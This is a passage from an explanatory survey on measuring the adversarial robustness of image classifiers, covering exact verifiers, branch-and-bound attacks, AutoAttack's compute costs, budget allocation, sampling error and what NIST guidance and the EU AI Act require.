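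The ranking also depends on the measure used. DeepFool and FAB sharply reduced accuracy with tiny ℓ2 changes, but they ranked near the bottom because they never brought accuracy below 1% in 1,000 iterations. A tester interested in small perturbations would have ranked them near the top.

Sheatsley and colleagues also compared each attack with a combined curve, which is less demanding than the frontier in *AttackBench*. At each perturbation size, their curve uses the accuracy under the single strongest attack, while the frontier uses the best result from any attack on each input. If three attacks leave 50%, 50% and 70% robust accuracy when run separately, but the model classifies only 20% of inputs correctly under all three, the combined curve would be at 50% and the frontier at 20%.

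### Searches that end in an example or a proof

If the network is small and piecewise linear, exact methods can reveal an adversarial example that every attack in the pool missed, which neither comparison can do. Most exact methods handle networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the search fixes which ReLUs are on or off, the network is linear, and its lowest margin is easy to compute.

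Suppose a model has one feature x, which starts at 0 and may move between −1 and 1, and one ReLU. Its margin is:

0.3 + 0.2x − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5)

At the start, lowering x reduces the margin, so a gradient attack moves to x = −1. The margin there is still 0.1, and the attack fails. An exact search checks both states of the ReLU:

| ReLU | Range of x | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −1 to 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.2x | 0.1, at x = −1 |
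| On | 0.5 to 1 | 1.3 − 1.8x | −0.5, at x = 1 |

The second case contains an adversarial example. If x could move by only 0.7, the lowest margins would be 0.16 and 0.04, which would prove that no adversarial example exists. If x could move by only 0.4, the ReLU could never switch on, so the search would need to check only one case.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write a whole network in this way. For a ReLU with input z and output y, where z can range from l to u, they use these constraints:

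y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

The constraints force y to be 0 if a = 0 and to equal z if a = 1. A mixed-integer solver, which handles both continuous and yes-or-no variables, then searches for an allowed input on which a wrong class has the highest score. If the solver shows that the constraints have no solution, the model is robust at the original input.

### What gradient attacks missed

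Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with PGD on networks that classify handwritten digits. The four networks below have the same design, but each was trained to be provably robust at its own ε. The solver determined whether an adversarial example exists within ε for every test image, so the last column is the true robust accuracy.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
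|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overestimated robustness by almost ten percentage points. It was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest successful change was close to ε in size. In those cases, only a small fraction of the allowed changes fool the model.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the smallest change that turns an input into an adversarial example. They started from an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and used Reluplex, an exact solver, to test whether a closer one existed. They repeated the test, narrowing the range of possible distances each time, until they knew the smallest one to within 0.001. Their network had only 72 hidden units, and they tried nine target classes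 for each of ten digits.

In ℓ∞ distance, the closest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that gradient attacks come close to the best possible attack. But in many cases the closest example was 30% or 40% closer, which could easily change the result of a test at a fixed ε.

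In the worst cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a poor local optimum. Random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step towards the known best example did. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for other targets too, so extra targets are not independent chances of success.

The same method can confirm that a defence works. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the smallest change needed to fool the network from an average of 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can find smaller changes in these cases, but the result covers only this tiny network and these inputs.

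Another way to improve on gradient descent is to search the network's linear regions without trying to cover them all. The attack in Croce and Hein (2018), *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, does this. In 17 of 18 experiments, it found smaller changes to the input than Carlini and Wagner's attack did, by up to 9%. When it fails, this doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

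### Why exact search scales badly

Each ReLU that might be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so the 72 units in Carlini and colleagues' network allow about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. A solver can rule out most of them together, but finding the smallest change is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. On the network without adversarial training, the solver Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches. It finished six in ℓ1, where the researchers' encoding needed an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

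The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to the difficulty, however. Many of them stay on or off for every allowed input and add no cases. These are Tjeng and colleagues' results for four digit networks at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image:

| Training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs, average | Average time | Unsettled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For provable robustness, with linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
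| Same method, smaller network | 4,804 | 121 | 4 s | None |
| Adversarial training, same smaller network | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.00% |
| For provable robustness, with semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.45% |

The smallest network took the longest. It had many undecided ReLUs, and it was the only network on which the solver could not rule out any wrong class in advance. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units, and the solver reached its time limit on 0.31% of images. That network had been trained for provable robustness, so this result does not show that the solver could handle an ordinary network of that size. A larger ε also makes the search harder for a given network, because it leaves at least as many ReLUs undecided.

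Most later verifiers use branch and bound, which avoids listing cases one by one. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the allowed set. To do this quickly, it replaces each undecided ReLU with a simpler range of possible outputs.
2. If the bound is above zero, the set contains no adversarial example.
3. If not, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and splits the set into two parts, one for each state. The bounds for the parts are usually tighter.
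4. It repeats this until every part has a bound above zero or it finds an adversarial example.

A verifier that stops after the first step is much faster but may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such method they tested in ℓ∞ could guarantee robustness only to changes less than half the size of the true smallest adversarial change. For a network that was robust up to ε = 0.1, the method could prove robustness only up to about 0.05.

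### An attack built from a verifier

Branch and bound can also serve as an attack. Verifiers usually split the part of the search space with the worst bound first. This suits proofs but seldom reaches the bottom of the search, where every ReLU is fixed and an adversarial example can be found directly. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which searches in a different order. It splits on eight ReLUs at a time, concentrates on the parts with the lowest bounds and quickly reaches the deeper levels of the search.

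BaB-Attack also uses failed attempts from PGD, a gradient attack, as a pool of inputs that almost fool the model. It starts from one of these inputs, fixes the ReLUs that have the same state across the pool, and uses an exact solver to try other states for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that had withstood very strong attacks: AutoAttack and two versions of targeted PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They removed every image that a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, could prove robust. This left 3,200 images across six networks whose robustness was still unknown. Given up to an hour per image, BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of them and an ordinary mixed-integer solver found 56. Square Attack, run for longer than in AutoAttack, found seven.

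On one digit network, BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for six images when it searched only from the top of the search tree, guided by the verifier's bounds. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and the full attack reached 32. So most of its success on this network came from combining exact search with the results of PGD.

### Attacked and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists within ε. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy left by the strongest attack. Counting the images in Zhang and colleagues' results gives these ranges for five of their networks:

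| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | After AutoAttack and PGD | After BaB-Attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller, adversarial training | 0.3 | 82.18% | 81.98% | 81.71% |
| Digits, larger, adversarial training | 0.3 | 73.62% | 73.30% | 67.46% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 2/255 | 53.49% | 53.43% | 44.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 2/255 | 21.07% | 20.81% | 9.00% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for provable robustness | 2/255 | 50.15% | Not needed | 50.15% |

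On the first network, AutoAttack and PGD together overestimated robust accuracy by 0.20 to 0.47 percentage points. On the last network, they found an adversarial example for every image that had one. Tjeng and colleagues had tested that network in 2017 with ordinary PGD and estimated its robust accuracy at 51.77%, which was 1.62 points too high. The stronger gradient attacks eliminated this error, but they used far more computation than most testers would use.

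The other three networks have gaps of roughly 6 to 12 points between attacked and certified accuracy, and BaB-Attack narrowed these gaps by only 0.06 to 0.32 points. This suggests that many of the images that were neither successfully attacked nor certified are robust and that the verifier is too weak to prove it, but the attack may also have run out of time.

Training affects the gap more than size does. The third and fifth networks have the same layers and were tested at the same ε, but the verifier left 914 images unsettled on one and none on the other, which was trained for provable robustness. That network is less accurate on unaltered images, at 60.86% compared with 74.18%.

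The gap between empirical and verified robustness depends partly on the attack used to measure empirical robustness. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) counts an image as empirically robust if it survives both a 40-step PGD attack and a further attack that runs repeatedly during branch and bound. A stronger attack before verification could narrow the gap even if the verifier proved no more images robust.

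The gaps in the table date from 2022, and newer verifiers may have reduced them, but the basic method has not changed. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls branch and bound the state of the art, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as the backbone of several advanced tools, including α,β-CROWN. How to choose which ReLU to split next is still a research problem. According to Zhang's slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, so the same tool can search for both proofs and adversarial examples.

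Zhang and colleagues intended their attack for models whose robustness must be known precisely, not for large vision models that verifiers can't handle. A tester can compare an attack on those large models only with other attacks.

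## What testing costs and how to spend the budget

A stronger attack usually takes more passes through the model, and every pass takes machine time. A tester with a fixed amount of time has to decide how many inputs to attack and how hard to attack each one.

### From passes to hours

The machine time for a test is the product of three numbers:

time = number of inputs × passes per input × time per pass

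The time per pass depends mainly on the model's size and the hardware. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one RTX A6000 GPU. The table gives their results for three adversarially trained models, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. The last column scales the time to the full test set of 10,000 images.

| Model | Passes per image | Time per pass | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
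|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 5,791 | 0.09 ms | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 6,683 | 0.37 ms | 41 min | 6.8 h |
| XCiT-L12 | 5,746 | 1.05 ms | 101 min | 16.8 h |

The full test of the WideResNet takes 10,000 × 6,683 passes, or about 67 million, which take 6.8 hours at 0.37 milliseconds each. Testing XCiT-L12, a vision transformer, takes slightly fewer passes than testing PreActResNet-18 but eleven times as long, because each pass is slower. GCG, the gradient attack on language models, takes far longer because it uses more passes and each one is usually slower.

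These times cover one model, one norm and one ε.

### Why robust models cost more to test

AutoAttack skips any input that an earlier attack has broken, so robust models take more passes to test. An input that survives all four attacks takes 9,727 passes: 200 for untargeted APGD, 1,800 for targeted APGD, 2,727 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. An input that untargeted APGD breaks takes at most 200.

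Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack's cost on 30 models in three norms. It ranged from 183 passes per image, on a model with no robust accuracy at all, to 7,566 on a model with a robust accuracy of 77.1%. A simple formula fits their results:

passes per image ≈ 200 + 95 × robust accuracy (in %)

For a robust accuracy of 77.1%, this gives 7,525. The formula comes within 120 passes of all 90 measurements.

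A tester therefore doesn't know how much compute AutoAttack will need until she knows roughly how robust the model is. Small values of ε also take more compute than large ones, because more images survive. If robust accuracy averages 50% over ten values of ε, the ten runs take about 49,500 passes per image.

Most of the computation goes to images that AutoAttack never breaks. On the WideResNet, 678 of the 1,000 images survived, and they used about 99% of the passes. This is hard to avoid because a tester can't tell in advance which images will survive, but cutting a small fraction of the passes used on them saves more computation than cutting a large fraction of the rest.

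### Buying the largest gain per pass

Scionis and colleagues designed a method that lets the tester set the number of passes in advance. The method starts from a pool of smallest-change attacks, including FMN, PDPGD, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts ε as it runs. Each attack can have an ordinary run, random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. Each run can use from 100 to 1,000 passes, in steps of 100.

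There are far too many combinations to try them all. A single attack with 15 possible runs and 11 budget levels for each, including zero, has about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations before any rules narrow the choice. Scionis and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm:

1. It starts with no attacks.
2. It considers every way to add a run or lengthen an existing one within the remaining budget.
3. For each option, it divides the gain in the optimality score, averaged over the training models, by the number of extra passes.
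4. It takes the option with the highest ratio and repeats from step 2, until it has spent the budget or no option improves the score.

Suppose the ensemble already contains attack A with 300 passes, and there are three options:

| Option | Extra passes | Gain in optimality | Gain per 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen A from 300 to 800 passes | 500 | 0.50 points | 0.10 |
| Add attack B | 200 | 0.40 points | 0.20 |
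| Restart A from a random point | 300 | 0.36 points | 0.12 |

The algorithm adds B, although lengthening A would bring the largest total gain. It then recalculates the other gains. If B has already found most of the small changes that a longer run of A would find, lengthening A may now gain only 0.15 points, and the restart becomes the best choice.

Scionis and colleagues ran every attack in the pool beforehand and recorded the smallest change found after every ten passes. The algorithm can therefore look up the result of any combination as it searches, without running any attacks.

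The resulting ensembles differ from a list of the best individual attacks. DDN had the highest ℓ2 score in *AttackBench*, but the algorithm never selected it for ℓ2. It chose ALMA, PDGD and the new version of APGD, presumably because DDN mostly duplicated their successes. The largest ℓ∞ ensemble uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for random restarts and only 100 for a chosen target class. The largest ℓ2 ensemble uses 4,000 passes for restarts and 4,700 for chosen target classes.

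### What three times the budget buys

Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose the ensembles and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table gives the average optimality score on those 13 models for three budgets. An ensemble would score 100% if it matched the results of running the whole pool at full length.

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
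| ℓ0 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.61% | 98.94% |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.36% | 99.56% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.47% | 99.57% |

Each increase of 4,000 passes improved the scores, but the second increase gained at most about half as much as the first. The scores on the 13 new models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those on the 17 training models, so the ensembles don't seem to overfit the training models.

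Optimality scores are a poor predictor of how much a reported robust accuracy would change with a larger budget. At the ε values normally used for ranking, tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. A tester who works only in ℓ∞ therefore gains very little from the extra 8,000 passes, but in ℓ1 the robust accuracy of one ImageNet model fell by 3.2 points.

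AutoAttack provides another comparison. These are the results of the 12,000-pass ensemble on the same 13 models, at the same standard values of ε:

| Norm | Models where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | AutoAttack's average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 1,565 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 4,322 |
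| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 5,062 |

In ℓ∞, AutoAttack found more adversarial examples than the ensemble on most of the models, with less than half the passes. Scionis and colleagues point out that the comparison favours AutoAttack, which uses all its passes at one ε, while their ensembles are designed to get the best result over the whole curve. The ensemble may also have found fewer because it relies almost entirely on restarts in ℓ∞, whereas AutoAttack does a full run for each of nine target classes.

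AutoAttack is the better choice for a single standard ε in ℓ∞. It is also better in ℓ1 on a small budget, where the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat it on only two of the 13 models. In ℓ2, the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on every model, using similar compute on average.

The ensembles have a clearer advantage when the tester wants the whole curve, because they produce it in one run. Measured by optimality over the curve, the 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. The narrow wins in ℓ∞ are not very reliable, however, because Scionis and colleagues joined AutoAttack's ten points with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is.

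The paper lists three limitations. First, the frontier comes from a pool of attacks, so a score near 100% doesn't mean that an ensemble is near the true worst case. Second, building the frontier takes a lot of computation on top of the 12,000 passes. In ℓ0 alone, running three attacks 15 times each takes up to 45,000 passes per image on every training model. Third, every attack in the pool uses gradients, so the ensembles can't be trusted on defences with gradient masking. A tester who uses the published ensembles avoids only the second problem.

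### Dropping attacks from AutoAttack

A cheaper option is to leave out parts of AutoAttack. Melis and colleagues compared the full sequence with its two APGD attacks alone. Besides the three adversarially trained models, they tested a network with k-winners-take-all, the defence that disrupts its own gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images in ℓ∞:

| Model | Untargeted APGD | Both APGD attacks | Full AutoAttack | Time, both APGD attacks | Time, full AutoAttack |
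|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 2 min | 9 min |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 9 min | 41 min |
| XCiT-L12 | 60.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 23 min | 101 min |
| k-winners-take-all | 34.4% | 23.3% | 13.7% | 3 min | 12 min |

On the adversarially trained models, leaving out FAB and Square Attack saved about three quarters of the time and missed adversarial examples for at most one image in 1,000. Leaving out targeted APGD as well would have raised measured robust accuracy by two to four points. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack alone lowered measured robust accuracy by almost ten points.

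Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models, and the full sequence when the tester suspects gradient masking. But a tester may have no reason to suspect it, so a small trial of Square Attack can help. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack broke 96 (41%) of the 233 images that had survived the other attacks. A trial on ten of these images, chosen at random, would have had a more than 99% chance of breaking at least one. It would have taken at most 50,000 passes, while the full test took almost 1.8 million.

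A small trial can miss a weaker effect. If Square Attack could break 2% of the survivors, a tester who tried it on ten images would have only an 18% chance of breaking at least one, and would need about 150 images for a 95% chance.

Some testers also cut the number of steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Using fewer steps and fewer images reduces the work of the gradient attacks by 90%. The paper reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. That difference combines the effect of the weaker attack with chance variation from the sample of images. All the models were tested on the same images, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would have shifted all their results together.

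### Reusing computation between steps

Cutting the number of steps treats every layer of the network alike, whereas *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) describes a method that skips individual layers. As PGD converges, its input and the values inside the network change only slightly from one step to the next. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the relative change in the layers' inputs had fallen to between 0.3% and 0.8% by the fifth measurement. In an ordinary network, it was still between 0.7% and 9.5%.

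Their attack, Spiking-PGD, compares each layer's current input aₜ with its previous one:

‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ < ρ

If the relative change in a layer's input is below the threshold ρ, the attack reuses the layer's last output instead of computing a new one. With ρ = 2%, for example, it would skip a layer whose input had changed by 0.5%. A higher threshold saves more computation but makes the attack less accurate.

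A reused output doesn't depend on the current input, so ordinary backpropagation would return a gradient of zero. Spiking-PGD instead passes the gradient backwards through the layer's own weights. It still has to do the backward computation, so most of the savings come from the forward pass.

The rule, as Hou and colleagues write it, compares only consecutive steps, so small changes could add up unnoticed. An input that drifts by 0.5% per step might be 10% away from its starting point after 20 steps, without any single step reaching a 2% threshold.

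Hou and colleagues report that Spiking-PGD was stronger than PGD and two similar attacks at every level of computation on three image datasets, especially on small budgets. They describe the loss of strength at higher thresholds as moderate, but show it only in graphs. They count the share of operations the attack carries out in full, which may not match the time saved on a real machine. The experiments used a small network and a reference budget of 20 steps, and did not compare Spiking-PGD with APGD or AutoAttack. The method is therefore more promising for adversarial training, which needs very many attacks that each take little computation, than for a final test.

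Even in training, the savings are smaller than the paper's claim of comparable performance with 30% of the computation. In its detailed results, a run with 28% of the computation produced a network with a robust accuracy of 43.66%, compared with 48.75% for ordinary adversarial training. Of the runs that matched ordinary training, the one that needed the least computation used 45% as much and reached 48.78%.

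### Testing fewer inputs

Halving the number of inputs halves the cost without weakening the attack, but the result becomes less precise. If robust accuracy is p and the tester chooses n inputs at random, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is about twice this. For a robust accuracy of 60%, with times for the WideResNet:

| Images | 95% margin of error | Both APGD attacks | Full AutoAttack |
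|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 1 min | 4 min |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 9 min | 41 min |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 points | 23 min | 1.7 h |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 1.5 h | 6.8 h |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Many published differences between attacks are a fraction of a percentage point, which would be meaningless if each attack had been tested on a different sample of 1,000 images. They can still be informative when both attacks are tested on the same images, because any extra adversarial example is a real failure of the model that the other attack missed.

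The same applies to comparing two models. Suppose that, under attack, both models classify 540 of 1,000 images correctly, only model A gets another 60 right, and only model B gets another 40 right. Robust accuracy is then 60% for A and 58% for B. With separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be ±4.3 points. With the same images it is ±2.0, because the 900 images on which the models agree don't affect the difference. Model A's two-point lead is still barely larger than the margin of error.

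Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can push the result either way, but it doesn't correct for a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is. Whether to spend compute on more images or a stronger attack depends on how strong the attack already is. For a tester running an ℓ∞ attack on 1,000 images with 4,000 passes per image, more images are the better choice. Tripling the passes would lower measured robust accuracy by about 0.1 points, while tripling the images would reduce the margin of error from ±3.0 to ±1.8 points.

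### When a cheap attack picks the wrong model

Testing more images doesn't help if the attack is very weak. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks with 10-step and 200-step PGD attacks. Both attacks used five restarts for each of two step sizes, with an ℓ2 perturbation limit of ε = 0.25. The 10-step attack took 2.15 GPU hours in total, and the 200-step attack took 41.03.

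The network ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its originally correct classifications under the 10-step attack but only 8.4% under the 200-step attack. Another network, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points between the two attacks. Across all 42 networks, the result of the 10-step attack had practically no relation to the further loss under the 200-step attack, with a rank correlation of −0.006.

A tester who runs a short attack on many models and keeps only the top few for a full test could discard the best one. This risk is probably smaller for adversarially trained models, where short and long attacks tend to give more similar results. Huang and colleagues chose small values of ε because their networks would have had too little robustness to compare at larger values.

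They found a better warning sign in the data from the short attack. For each image, they compare how much the margin falls after a single FGSM-like step and after ten PGD steps:

drift = (drop after 10 steps − drop after one step) / drop predicted by the gradient

Suppose the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 2.0. A single step lowers it by 1.2 and ten steps lower it by 2.2, so the drift is (2.2 − 1.2)/2.0 = 0.5. A high drift means the attack gained a lot by changing direction, which suggests more steps would lower the margin further. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss.

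Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points under the longer, 200-step attack. If a tester could run that attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would catch 11 of the 17. Choosing by survival under the short attack would catch five, about as many as choosing at random. Drift helps a tester decide where to run the longer attack but doesn't replace it, since six fragile networks would still not be tested with it.

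### Spending in stages

An attack that takes little compute is sometimes enough to reject a model. Suppose a model must have a robust accuracy of at least 50%, and a short attack has already reduced it to 40% on 1,000 images. Further attacks can only lower that figure, and the sampling error is about three points, so the tester can reject the model without running them. If the short attack leaves accuracy at 60%, the tester can't yet tell whether the model meets the requirement, because a stronger attack might lower it below 50%.

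Scionis and colleagues apply this reasoning to a choice between two defences. The tester runs the full 12,000-pass ensemble on an established defence and the 4,000-pass version on a new one. If the new defence's curve lies below the established one's at every ε, more passes can't raise it, so the tester can reject the new defence after a third of the passes. If the curves are close or cross, the tester continues the same run to 8,000 or 12,000 passes.

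Their rejection holds only for this test, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it more than it lowers the new defence's. This matters most when the established defence has gradient masking, because the ensembles contain no attack that would expose the masking.

Together, these results suggest the following procedure for image classifiers:

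1. **Fix the decision first.** The tester writes down the norm, ε and the robust accuracy that the model must reach, or the fully tested rival that it must beat.
2. **Check the gradients on about ten images.** Zero gradients or an unstable loss call for a fitted attack.
3. **Run untargeted APGD on 1,000 images.** The tester rejects any model whose robust accuracy is already below the requirement by more than the sampling error. She does not reject a model merely for ranking lower than others at this stage.
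4. **Run targeted APGD on the surviving images** and reject models in the same way.
5. **Try Square Attack on a few dozen survivors.** A success suggests gradient masking, and the model then needs an attack designed for it.
6. **Spend the rest on the undecided models.** If the result is within the sampling error of the requirement, the tester adds images. If longer runs or new attacks keep lowering it, she adds passes.

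Suppose a tester has 20 models the size of the WideResNet. Running the full AutoAttack on 1,000 images for each would take about 13.6 hours. Running only untargeted APGD first takes 24 minutes for all 20. If 12 models fail, targeted APGD on the other eight takes another 64 minutes. If five more fail, the rest of AutoAttack on the last three takes 95 minutes. The total is just over three hours. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because AutoAttack would finish sooner on the weak models than these times assume.

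The saving depends on most models failing early. If all 20 passed the APGD stages, the tester would have to run the full sequence on every one, and the staged test would save nothing.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

Neither of the two best-known official texts specifies how strong an attack testers must use. The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It defines terms and describes attacks, as well as countermeasures and their limits. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language, and it lists evaluation among the field's main challenges.

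Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Those systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article explicitly mentions adversarial examples and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. It doesn't specify a norm, ε, number of passes or minimum robust accuracy. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could supply some of these details.

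One company could support its robustness claim with a single FGSM step and another with a full AutoAttack run plus a fitted attack, under the wording of Article 15 alone. Their figures would not be comparable, and the company with the weaker test might report higher robustness. A regulator or customer comparing them would need to know the attack, its settings, the number of passes, the number of inputs and the permitted changes.
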